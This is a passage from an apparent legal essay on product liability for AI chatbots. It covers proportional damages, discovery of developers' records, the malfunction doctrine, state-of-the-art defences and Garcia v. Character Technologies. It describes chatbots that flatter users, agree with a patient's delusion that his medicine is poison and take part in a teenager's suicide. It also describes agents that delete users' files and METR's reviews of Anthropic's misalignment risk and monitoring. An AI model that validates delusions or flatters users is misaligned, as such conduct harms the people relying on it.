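Courts developed proportional damages mainly for patients, who were already in danger when they went to a doctor. A suicidal user who confides in a chatbot is in a similar position, but a hospital attacked by a hacker is not, and a court may be reluctant to let it collect 10 per cent of its losses from a developer whose model probably made no difference. Victims with stronger claims might also object, because the developer has the right incentives only if a victim whose injury the other design had a 60 per cent chance of preventing receives $3 million instead of $5 million. If courts used proportional damages only for chances below half, the developer would pay $80 million for omitting the weaker filter and $200 million for omitting the stronger one.

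If the conversation log survives, a court should run it through the proposed filter before dividing any damages. If the filter would have missed the user's messages, its absence did not reduce the user's chance of avoiding the injury. A user whose injury it would probably have prevented can recover in full under the ordinary rule. Proportional damages make most sense when the logs are gone, or when the filter would certainly have intervened but there was less than an even chance that the user would have heeded it.

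## Who holds the evidence and who bears the burden of proof

A user who sues over a chatbot can often produce a transcript of his own conversation. The developer holds nearly everything else that would help him prove a safer design, including test results, training data and records of the alternatives its engineers rejected. Under section 2(b), he therefore has to prove his case largely from the developer's files.

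### Opaque models and secretive companies

Lawyers often call AI models "black boxes", a phrase that covers two separate problems. The technical problem is that nobody, including the developer's engineers, can fully trace why a model produced a particular output. The secrecy problem is that outsiders cannot see the developer's data, tests and rejected options.

It is technically difficult to determine why an AI model gave a particular answer. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* reviews attempts to do so. One early technique marked the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's answer, and it seemed to pick out the bird in a photograph of a bird. Researchers then found that it produced similar results on untrained models, so the marks were poor evidence of what a model had learned. A chatbot's explanation of its own answer is no better, since it may be persuasive without matching how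 the chatbot reached that answer.

The scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin feared that self-driving cars would turn negligence trials into expensive arguments about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan thinks this worry is probably overblown. In a negligence suit against a carmaker, courts look at the company's policies, its decision to release the car and the overall fatality rate. In a suit against an employer for careless supervision, they look at accident rates and the quality of the training. Courts regularly judge human error without a neuroscientific explanation of it, and Ramakrishnan sees no reason to require more explanation for a model's errors.

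His point is about negligence, but it applies at least as well to an alternative-design claim, which depends on comparing how two designs behave. The heart patient whose chatbot agreed that his pills contained poison does not have to show which weights produced that reply. His expert can run the same conversation through both designs and compare the replies.

Technical opacity makes the comparison more expensive because somebody has to train and test an alternative model. For most leading models, only the developer has the weights, data and computing power to do that. Secrecy is therefore the bigger obstacle for a claimant, though it would matter less if experts could predict the effects of a change without training a model. Publishing the weights helps because outsiders can then test the model and add filters to it, but they still cannot see the training data or the developer's earlier experiments.

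### What discovery can supply

In an American civil suit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath before the trial. This process, called discovery, could give the heart patient's lawyers four useful kinds of record:

| Developer's record | What it might prove in his case |
|---|---|
| Evaluations, or tests of the model's behaviour | The developer tested only short conversations, or an earlier version corrected users more reliably. |
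| Ablations, or experiments that remove one component and measure the difference | Without a certain training reward, the model agreed with false beliefs less often and lost little usefulness. |
| Launch debates | An engineer proposed a medical filter, estimated its cost and lost the argument. |
| Logs | A detector had noticed the danger, or other users had gone back to their doctors after an interruption. |

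The ablations would help the claimant most, because each one already compares two designs. If the developer ran one before releasing the model, it would struggle to argue that the alternative was unavailable or that the claimant's expert had invented it for the trial.

Internal debates over a launch make more dramatic evidence, but a rushed launch mainly shows carelessness. The Raines' original complaint, filed before they could demand any of OpenAI's documents, alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day. It alleges that this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. A complaint in another case, which Ramakrishnan also cites, alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board while knowing about the shortened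 tests. In its defence, OpenAI points to its published safety scorecard. The internal messages and full test results could help to settle which account is right. For the design claim, though, the Raines' lawyers would want a message in which somebody proposed a workable safeguard.

A company may also say it does not have the evidence. Rane reports that in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case over a fatal crash involving the carmaker's Autopilot system, Tesla long maintained that it lacked the data that would show what caused the crash. The claimants hired a forensic expert who recovered the data, and they won a jury verdict of $329 million. Most claimants could not pay for that kind of search without a law firm willing to take the financial risk.

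### What discovery may not reach

Trade secrets can limit a claimant's access to evidence, but they seldom block it completely. A judge can let the claimant's lawyers and experts see confidential material on condition that they show it to nobody else. That may be enough for the heart patient, but the next claimant may have to seek the same material again.

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, gives some idea of what capable outsiders can establish with privileged access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review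 but made no redactions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A claimant's expert without discovery would have only the published report and would miss this.

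Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of training, was commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later, under an arrangement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the basis for them.

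Access seems to make outsiders more willing to disagree with a company. After seeing private material for an earlier report, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even so, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained uncertain about it. Access to a developer's files would not always settle an alternative-design claim either.

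These reviews concern catastrophic risk, which is a very different question from whether a filter would have protected one man with heart disease. Unlike METR, the heart patient could have a court order the developer to produce its records, but he would probably not have anyone as well qualified as METR to interpret them.

Ramakrishnan expects injured people to have trouble finding experts who are both competent and willing to testify. Much of the relevant expertise is in the companies that build frontier models. Former employees of these companies founded many of the leading independent testing groups, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that some of these founders still own shares in their old firms and have friends there. The groups also depend on developers for access to models, so they could lose work by testifying against one. (Anthropic now says its evaluators should not hold equity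 in the company they evaluate, which deals with the problem of shareholding.) Academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

A judge can also dismiss a claim before discovery begins if the complaint does not describe a valid legal claim, even assuming every allegation in it is true. A plaintiff may therefore have to describe a safer design before seeing the developer's documents needed to describe it. This is less of a problem for filters and automatic endings, which anyone can propose, than for a change to the training reward. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims over a chatbot to proceed past this stage in 2025.

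Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many negligence claims early, so that fear of lawsuits does not make developers withdraw useful abilities. But some people with good claims would then lose before seeing the evidence.

### Making developers publish more

The mildest remedy is to require developers to disclose some of this material even if no one has sued. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already do this to a limited extent. As Ramakrishnan describes them, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and the RAISE Act requires large developers to adopt and publish written protocols for preventing "critical harm". Both laws also require developers to report safety incidents.

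The California law covers, among other things, a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or that does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A hospital suing over such an attack could compare the developer's published procedures with the developer's conduct and with a rival's procedures. The heart patient would gain much less, because one man's heart attack is not the kind of catastrophe these laws were written for, and a description of procedures would not tell him whether an engineer had tested a medical filter or what the results were.

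Rane wants developers to publish detailed analyses of how their models behave, including how they are likely to fail with ordinary users. She says the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publicly reveal any such testing. OpenAI's scorecard shows that this is an overstatement, but a scorecard is much less useful than the tests behind it.

Suppose the developer in the heart patient's case had to publish a full list of its tests. His lawyers would see that none of the test conversations ran past a few dozen messages, and they could put that in the complaint, which might get them to discovery. They would still have to find a safer design that worked, pay an expert to test it and persuade a jury.

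### Inferring a defect from the failure

Suppose a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, and a fire then destroys the wreck. The driver cannot say which part was faulty. Section 3 of the Third Restatement lets a jury infer that the car was defective if accidents of this kind ordinarily result from a defect and the evidence suggests that this one was not caused entirely by something else. The driver does not have to identify the flaw or propose better brakes. Many states accept some version of this rule, which is called the *malfunction doctrine*.

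Section 3 closely resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the nature of an accident. Twerski and Henderson wrote in 2000 that most of the cases courts cite to support the consumer expectations test are really of this type. If so, section 3 could give claimants in strict states much of what that test gives them elsewhere.

The heart patient would argue that a chatbot has plainly malfunctioned when it tells a man that his heart medicine is poison. If the judge agreed, the patient would have met his burden of production on the defect, and the jury could find for him on that issue without hearing about a safer design, such as a filter or a different training reward. The developer could still call witnesses, and the jury could believe them. The patient would also have to prove that the chatbot's replies were the reason he stopped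 taking his pills.

Courts have not settled whether section 3 covers chatbots. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule in negligence, which would also protect people injured by models that were never sold. He offers several ways to define a "behavioural malfunction". A court could consider whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, whether it violated a clear expectation of safety, or whether it departed from the developer's own specific intentions. In the stronger version of his proposal, the developer would also have to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

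The doctrine is easiest to apply to shocking behaviour and less useful for ordinary mistakes. A medical chatbot that invents an obviously false fact has malfunctioned, but one that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis may not have. Ramakrishnan also imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a model that he is researching AI liability, discusses suicide with it as a legal problem, and later kills himself using information it gave him. The model's answers contributed to his death, but it is hard to say that the model malfunctioned. The doctrine would also do little for the victims of a hacker whose model followed his instructions.

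A careful developer might well miss a very rare failure. The chatbot in the crisis-filter example had 20 billion conversations a year and caused 40 serious injuries, or one for every 500 million conversations. Such rarity complicates Ramakrishnan's argument that an egregious failure strongly suggests that the developer either missed a precaution that would have detected the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. A jury that has read one terrible transcript cannot tell whether the model fails once in 500 million conversations or once in 500. A developer that has kept its logs can, and the doctrine would give it a reason to bring the figure to court.

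### Moving the burden to the developer

A court or legislature could go further and make the developer prove that its design was acceptable, as California does under *Barker v. Lull*. This matters most when nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question. If nobody tested a medical filter in long conversations, for example, the experts on each side may be equally convincing, and the heart patient then wins on that issue only if the developer has the burden of persuasion.

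The usual justification for placing the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer is better placed to obtain the evidence. Rane uses this argument to propose a set of rebuttable presumptions, which a court accepts unless the other side disproves them. Two of them are for courts. The first is that an AI system behaves differently from a human and is harder to predict, so those who create or use the system must supply the evidence about it. The second is that nobody should use AI where its decisions have a significant possibility of harming people.

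A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough analyses of the model's behaviour and having independent testers try it on a representative sample of its real uses. It would have to make the data and code available for checking, though it could show them privately to trusted outsiders if they contained trade secrets. It would also need a new review before anyone used the model for a new purpose. Rane wants judges to find out whether the developer removed embarrassing examples from its results. Meeting all these conditions would give a developer more protection in court, where it would otherwise be fully exposed to liability.

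The developer of the heart patient's chatbot would easily fail Rane's test, because its short test conversations did not represent how people used the product. Under her proposal, the developer also could not blame the patient for trusting the chatbot, because regulators would presume that people will mistake such systems for something human.

Her proposal fits an alternative-design claim imperfectly, because the presumptions concern what a developer could have foreseen, and the developer can rebut them by being diligent and open. Suppose this developer had tested long conversations, published the alarming results and then released the model without a cheap filter that would have solved the problem. It would have done much of what she wants, but its design would still be less safe than it could have been. To cover that case, a court would have to presume that a safer design was feasible and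 let the developer prove otherwise. The presumption against using AI wherever it might harm people is also very broad for a general-purpose chatbot, since almost anyone may ask it about medicine, money or despair.

Reversing the burden can be unfair to a developer, who may be unable to prove that no better design existed, because a claimant can always think of another one. A fairer rule would make the claimant name a specific safeguard and then require the developer to show why it would not have worked or was not worth having. The heart patient could name "a filter for medical delusions" without access to the company's files.

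### Would developers stop looking?

The most serious objection to relying on liability is that it may discourage companies from running tests or recording the results, so the evidence may never exist. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that investigates a danger can cite its diligence in court, but it also creates evidence that the product causes harm and that managers knew. That knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct. Makers of toxic substances have for decades had the same reason to avoid testing. He thinks the problem may be worse in AI, because regulators require many other manufacturers to test their products and report hazards, but put much less pressure on AI developers to do so.

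Celone, McGregor and colleagues make a similar argument about what happens after an accident (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor*, 2026). Engineers have to work out why a system failed to repair it, and their analysis gives claimants evidence of fault and defective design. Companies therefore write too few of these analyses, and their boards do not learn about incidents they are supposed to oversee.

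Celone and colleagues borrow their solution from aviation and healthcare. A company would keep automatic factual records separate from its lawyers' investigations and from its assessment of its own liability. Engineers would still receive objective safety findings as requirements. A threshold fixed in advance, based on the company's past incidents, would determine when an investigation came under legal privilege, which protects confidential work with lawyers from discovery. They also want legislation to shield companies from liability for reporting incidents.

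This might well produce more safety knowledge, but it could make alternative designs harder to prove. The heart patient's lawyers would learn from the factual records what the chatbot did. For section 2(b), they need the analysis of why it did so and what would have prevented it, and the privilege could cover some of that. Perhaps that is acceptable if the analysis would not otherwise exist. The privilege would be harder to defend in a state that also made the patient prove the safer design.

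Sharkey, by contrast, argues that liability has an "information-forcing role". Her main example is prescription drugs. Trials before approval cannot reveal every danger, because a much larger and more varied group of people will take the drug afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards and encourage manufacturers to disclose risks promptly. Regulators can then use this information. Manufacturers' duties to test and warn can also continue after a sale, so she thinks an AI developer could not test a model once, file the results and ignore what happened when people started using it.

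Car recalls offer some support for this outside medicine. Conor Reynolds, whose research Ramakrishnan cites, found that private lawyers had played a direct part in starting them. He argued that the risk-utility test encourages this work because claimants have to pay an engineer to examine the design closely. This counts in favor of the alternative-design requirement, since a claimant who could win without explaining what was wrong might never find out. Ramakrishnan replies that it seems wrong to make an injured person with a good claim pay more for the benefit of everyone else. He adds that lawyers will look for evidence of wrongdoing anyway, since it increases the damages.

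Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic still. They argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that careful documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said much the same about nuclear operators. They also note that Japan's nuclear industry overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" before the Fukushima disaster, so fear of lawsuits is not the only reason companies avoid bad news. But nuclear operators, like drug companies, have regulators who demand records. Sharkey's drug example, which starts with trials that the law required, is good evidence that liability adds to the information regulators already make companies produce, but weaker evidence that liability alone would produce it.

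The two sides are partly describing different points in time. A lawsuit brings out documents that already exist, while the prospect of being sued may stop a company from creating such documents at all. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who loses the case when the evidence is missing.

Suppose a developer expects $100 million in claims over a certain danger, and a cheap experiment has an even chance of showing that a $20 million filter would prevent the injuries. If claimants must prove that a safer design was feasible and nobody else can run the experiment, a developer that doesn't run it pays nothing. Running it has an expected cost of $10 million, because there is an even chance the developer will learn that it needs the filter. If the developer bears the burden instead, it cannot justify its design without the experiment and pays $100 million. If it runs the experiment, it either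 proves that the filter would not have helped or installs it, so the expected cost is again $10 million. Skipping the experiment therefore saves the developer $10 million when claimants bear the burden of proof and costs it an extra $90 million when the developer does.

Real developers have other reasons to test, including their reputations and the wish not to hurt anyone, and outsiders can sometimes run the experiment. The example also assumes that a danger can be fixed once it is found. If a developer finds a danger it cannot fix and releases the model anyway, the test results may be the best evidence for punitive damages, whoever has the burden of proof on the design. Ramakrishnan's worry is most convincing in this situation. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that harm someone after failing to look for the danger or to hire independent investigators.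 But he doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require the investigations before anyone is hurt.

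## The state-of-the-art defence when models change within months

A claim over a chatbot may take years to reach trial, and by then the claimant's expert may have a safeguard that works. The developer will reply that nobody had that safeguard when it released the model, an argument lawyers call the state-of-the-art defence. This defence is already hard to apply to boats and asbestos, which stay the same after the sale. A hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, may change several times between its release and the conversation that injures someone.

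### Custom, feasibility and knowledge

Courts have used "state of the art" to mean what an industry usually did, what engineers could feasibly have built, or what scientists could have known about a danger. Ausness finds in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* that some courts also use it to mean published technical standards and government rules.

Courts have been wary of accepting industry custom as a defence since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo in a storm. Tugs did not usually carry working radio receivers, which could have picked up a storm warning. The court still held the owner liable because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo, as Kierans and colleagues explain. Learned Hand, the judge who later proposed the B < PL formula, wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

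Many courts still let juries in design cases hear evidence of industry custom, as one factor among several. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to allow such evidence in a 1987 case about a worker who had stumbled and hit the unguarded "down" button of a hoist. The jury never learned that at least nine in ten American control boxes also lacked a guard.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, suggests giving industry custom more weight in AI negligence cases. Courts already judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their professions, and Choi thinks this may suit a field where practices are changing fast and experts disagree. Developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable conduct. But Choi also describes AI developers as a small community with similar methods. In an industry that small, a few rivals could make a careless practice customary by all adopting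 it.

Feasibility was the issue in the Texas Supreme Court's *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980). A dealer sold a fishing boat in March 1973. That May it hit a stump and threw Samuel Bailey into the water, where the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor if the driver falls out. Boat racers had used homemade ones for thirty years, and an inventor had applied for a patent on a simple version in January 1973. But he kept it secret until he got the patent in 1974, and the dealer's witnesses knew of none on sale before then. By the trial in 1978, the dealer was installing kill switches itself.

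The jury found no defect. An intermediate court ordered a new trial because it thought the dealer's evidence about 1973 concerned only how careful the dealer had been, which is irrelevant in strict liability. The Texas Supreme Court disagreed and restored the judgment for the dealer. In its view, the state of the art differs from custom and includes scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practicalities of putting a design to use. A claimant can rely on a design that nobody was selling if somebody could have developed it, but the jury may also hear why it was not yet available.

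A dissenting judge in the Texas Supreme Court thought the majority had in effect allowed industry custom as a defence. He argued that a circuit breaker would have been cheap and easy to fit in 1973, and that the lack of kill switches on the market reflected the industry's practice. Ausness defends the result by arguing that the dealer probably could not have developed a switch itself, but that reasoning applies less to a company that trains its own models.

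The third meaning, what scientists could have known, arose in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers with asbestos diseases sued the manufacturers for failing to warn them, and the manufacturers replied that nobody could have discovered the danger at the time. The judges assumed this was true but still rejected the defence. They reasoned that strict liability concerns the product rather than the manufacturer's fault, and that manufacturers can spread the cost through their prices. They also thought the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so a company should not benefit from spending too little. They left open whether the same rule should apply to missing safety devices.

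The court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle*, a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a girl's teeth. Most courts now agree that a company need not warn of dangers nobody could have discovered, although *Feldman* made the company prove that the information was unavailable. (European law has a similar development-risk defence.)

### The defence in state statutes

Several legislatures have enacted the defence, with very different effects. Arizona's protection is among the strongest. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Affirmative defenses*, a company avoids liability completely if it proves that its design matched the state of the art when it first sold the product. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Exemptions from liability* (2020), a company avoids liability if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left its control.

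New Jersey splits the burden of proof. According to the New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative exists, and a company that raises the defence must then prove that the technology was not available in time. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Lewis v. American Cyanamid Company*, a man suing over foggers with a flammable propellant had enough evidence of a safer propellant to reach a jury. He could still lose if the defendants proved that the safer propellant was not feasible when the foggers left the factory.

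Other statutes offer a weaker defence. The Florida Statutes' *State-of-the-art defense for products liability* (2025) only requires jurors to consider what was known at the time of manufacture. The Indiana Code's *Rebuttable presumption* (2026) and the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2025) presume that a product that matched the state of the art is not defective unless the claimant proves otherwise. Both could let a manufacturer rely on industry custom, because Indiana refers to the "generally recognized" state of the art and Kentucky also accepts "prevailing standards". The Missouri Revised Statutes use the phrase only for undiscoverable dangers, and allow the defence only against strict liability claims for failure to warn.

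### Choosing a date for a hosted model

These statutes all assume that a product has a date of manufacture or sale. The heart patient's case shows what can happen when it has several possible dates. (All the dates in this example are invented.)

The developer finishes training its model on 1 September 2025 and releases it on 1 November. On 15 January 2026, university researchers publish a working filter for delusions about medicine. The developer retrains the model on 1 March to improve its programming, but does not add the filter. The patient's crucial conversation takes place on 20 April, and he has his heart attack that week. Testing the filter and fitting it to the developer's system would have taken eight weeks, so the filter could not have been running before 12 March.

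| Possible date | Statutory wording that might point to it | Had the researchers published the filter? | Could the developer have had it running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training, 1 September 2025 | Florida: "the time of manufacture" | No | No |
| Release, 1 November 2025 | Arizona: "first sold by the defendant" | No | No |
| Last update, 1 March 2026 | New Jersey: "left the control of the manufacturer", if each update is a new product | Yes | No |
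| Conversation, 20 April 2026 | New Jersey, if a hosted model stays in the developer's control until it answers the user | Yes | Yes |

The date matters mainly if "state of the art" means what was feasible. If it means industry custom, and no rival has adopted the filter, the evidence favours the developer on all four dates. If it means what could have been known, the defence does not help the developer on any of them, because longer test conversations would have revealed the danger before release.

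The patient might still win under one of the earlier dates. Following *Boatland*, his lawyers could argue that the developer was capable of building such a filter itself in 2025. They would need good evidence that it would have worked on the full model. In a 1974 case that Ausness describes, a Wyoming court rejected a proposed device for detaching the trailer from an out-of-control truck, although an expert had produced a drawing and a small model of the device. A filter that researchers had tried only on a much smaller AI model could meet the same objection. Choi adds that a reasonable developer would not be expected to use cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice.

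Courts usually judge a design by the standards at the time of sale because the manufacturer can do little to change the product afterwards. In 1970 an aeroplane built in 1952 crashed in Colorado, and its seats broke loose and blocked the exit. Stronger seats were in use by then, but the manufacturer won the lawsuit, partly because nobody would expect a 1952 aeroplane to have all the safety features of a 1970 one. A chatbot's developer chooses what to run each day, so a person who opens the chatbot in April 2026 has much less reason to expect only the safeguards of the previous November.

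For filters, system prompts and other safeguards that the developer can change without retraining, the fairest date is therefore probably the date of the conversation, with some time allowed for testing. Changing the weights takes longer, so the date when the developer deployed that version is a better starting point. For weights that anyone can download, the date should be when the developer published them.

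Using the original release date would be particularly odd when an update introduced the danger. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the update that made it flatter users almost a year later, so using the release date would mean asking what could have fixed an update that did not yet exist. But using the date of the last update for every safeguard would give developers a reason to leave old models alone, because each update would expose them to newer comparisons. Using the date of the conversation avoids that problem.

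Arizona's wording hardly allows this approach unless each update counts as a new product. Choi also doubts whether a system that teams continually manage is a "product". If it is a service, the patient would have to rely on negligence, and a jury could then consider what the developer should have done up to 20 April.

### Warnings and repairs after release

Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a company may also have to warn users about a substantial danger it learns of after a sale, if it can identify and reach them and the danger is great enough to justify the burden of warning them. The Iowa Legislature expressly preserved this duty despite the state-of-the-art defence. So if the developer learned in early April that its model agreed with delusions in long conversations, it might have had to warn the heart patient even if it was not at fault for the design. The developer could easily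 have shown a warning on his screen, but he already believed that his pills were poisoned and might have ignored it.

Section 11 imposes no general duty to recall or repair a product. It makes a company liable only for carelessly handling a recall that the government ordered or the company chose to start. This rule makes more sense for cars, which are expensive to find and refit, than for a hosted model. OpenAI, for example, restored an earlier version for everyone in about a day. Kierans and colleagues draw on cybersecurity for the idea of a developer's "duty to patch", which could help the patient even in a state that judged the design as of its release.

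If the developer adds the filter on 10 May, after the heart attack, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the plaintiff's lawyers from using the fix to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might leave a danger in place for fear that repairing it would look like an admission of fault. A judge may admit the fix for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or proving that the filter was feasible if the developer disputes this. The developer can prevent that second use by conceding that it could have added the filter and arguing only that the filter was not worth its false alarms.

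Rule 407 applies only to measures a company takes after the injury, so it does not exclude the researchers' January paper or any fix the developer made before 20 April. Arizona is stricter, because the Arizona Revised Statutes (2025) do not allow advances in technology or design changes made after the first sale to be used as direct evidence of a defect. A separate provision, the Arizona Revised Statutes' *Reasonable remedial measures; cause of action; punitive damages* (2005), covers a safety review that leads to a reasonable repair. Claimants can use the review to prove that a precaution was feasible but not that the product was defective, which gives companies some reassurance about investigating dangers in writing.

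The lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco are in state court, where Rule 407 does not apply. California has a similar rule, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not cover strict liability claims. So a jury might hear about OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence that the earlier design was defective.

### Judging old choices with hindsight

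Jurors who know that harm occurred may think the danger was always obvious. The advocacy group Fathom sympathises with jurors who must decide whether a developer's safeguards and tests were a reasonable choice ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. Fathom adds that AI will have changed so much by the time of the verdict that companies may learn little from the decision about what to do next. That is probably true of a verdict about a particular filter, but less true of one about a basic practice such as testing long conversations.

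Even experts can find it hard to say when a danger became knowable. In *Feldman*, the jury had to decide when between 1956 and 1963 the manufacturer should have known that its antibiotic caused permanent staining. A 1956 study found that the drug accumulated in the growing bones and teeth of mice. Studies in 1959 and 1960 found fluorescence, but no staining, in patients who had taken massive doses. The link became clear only in 1963, when doctors complained to the manufacturer. In an AI case, the whole sequence might take months rather than years.

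The judges in *Beshada* thought that disputes over what was knowable would confuse jurors and cost too much, so they concluded that courts should not ask the question. Under that rule, relying on hindsight would not be a mistake, because it would no longer matter when a danger was discovered. But companies would have to pay for dangers that nobody could have found.

AI cases may be easier to judge fairly than asbestos cases, because research papers and code are dated and developers can keep old versions of their models. At a trial in 2028, the patient's expert should test the January 2026 filter on the model the patient used, because a 2028 filter would reflect two more years of research. The heart attack could still sway jurors, although the requirement to identify a safer design from the time should help a little.

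### When nobody knows how to make the model safe

The requirement can favour the developer of the more dangerous of two releases. Suppose one developer's model causes $100 million of injuries that a $20 million filter would have prevented, and another's causes $1 billion of injuries that no known method would have prevented. Under section 2(b), only the first developer is liable.

New Jersey once allowed design-defect claims without proof of a feasible safer design. In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a man dived into an above-ground swimming pool and hit his head when his hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom. The state's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the pool defective if its risks outweighed its usefulness, even if no safer lining existed. In 1987 the legislature replaced that rule with an exemption for products that had no feasible alternative.

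The exemption does not apply if a judge finds three things by clear and convincing evidence: the product is egregiously unsafe or ultra-hazardous; ordinary users cannot know its risks, or it threatens other people with serious injury; and it has "little or no usefulness". A model that helped criminals attack hospitals might meet the first two conditions, but it would not meet the third if millions of people also used it to write software and translate letters.

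The third condition does not involve weighing benefits against risks. A model that gave its users $20 billion of benefit and caused $30 billion of injuries would do more harm than good, but it would not be useless. For the same reason, a highly useful model would probably fall outside the Third Restatement's "manifestly unreasonable" exception.

A claimant might argue that not releasing the model was a safer alternative. New Jersey's statute rules this out, because the alternative must not substantially impair the product's function, and a model that nobody can use has no function. The argument that the developer should have delayed the release has a timing problem. In *Boatland*, the Texas Supreme Court considered how feasible a kill switch was when the dealer sold the boat, even though the dealer could have waited a year and sold it with one.

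Restricting what the model can do is more promising. A developer that cannot train an agent to stop deleting other people's files can still make it ask for permission before deleting anything. This permission step is ordinary software and was feasible on the day of release. A developer that says no fix existed may mean only that any fix would have made the model less useful. If the permission step would cost users $300 million in lost time and prevent the second developer's $1 billion of injuries, leaving it out fails the B < PL test. The developer would probably answer that the point of an agent is to work without supervision, and a court that agreed might find that the change impaired its function too much.

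Restrictions help least when the danger comes from an ability that people also want, such as finding flaws in software. If nobody can reliably tell attackers from defenders, any restriction strong enough to stop attackers will also stop many defenders, so the developer may well win under section 2(b).

The *Beshada* judges might object that the industry could have found a better method if it had spent more on research. Ausness thinks this argument works only when an industry controls the pace of its own technology, since liability cannot speed up discoveries that have to come from elsewhere. Leading AI developers probably have more control than most manufacturers, because they hold the models, the computing power and much of the expertise. Their claim that nobody knew how to prevent a danger therefore deserves more scrutiny than the same claim from a boat dealer. But Ramakrishnan warns that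 liability may discourage developers from investigating risks, so making them liable for dangers they cannot yet fix would not necessarily produce more safety research.

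## How United States lawsuits and bills treat the requirement

The best-known American lawsuits over chatbots come from Florida and California, where a claimant can win a design claim without proving an alternative design. Florida's highest court rejected the requirement in *Aubin*, and California has not required such proof since *Barker*. The suits will therefore test the requirement less than some commentary suggests. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the coordinated cases against OpenAI in San Francisco as the litigation that will rewrite product liability law for AI. Those cases may well change the law in other ways, but a family that wins in California on consumer expectations could still have lost in Texas, where the requirement applies.

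So far, judges have mostly had to decide something more basic, which is whether a chatbot counts as a "product".

### *Garcia* and the product question

Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he started using the chatbot app Character.AI in April 2023. He mostly talked to chatbots playing characters based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months and gave up basketball. She also alleges that his therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google, which had a licence to use the company's model.

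In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words and that the app was a service, not a product. The judge rejected most of these arguments. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide what had happened.

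The defendants compared the app to video games and other media that the First Amendment protects, but the judge thought they had not explained how it was similar. She drew on an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are "hateful". The judge was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point, so the defendants could raise the argument again later.

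The First Amendment defence could affect which alternative designs a claimant chooses. A developer would have a better chance of using it against a proposal to retrain the model to stop agreeing with users than against a proposal to check users' ages, because retraining would change what the model tells users, while age checks have little to do with speech.

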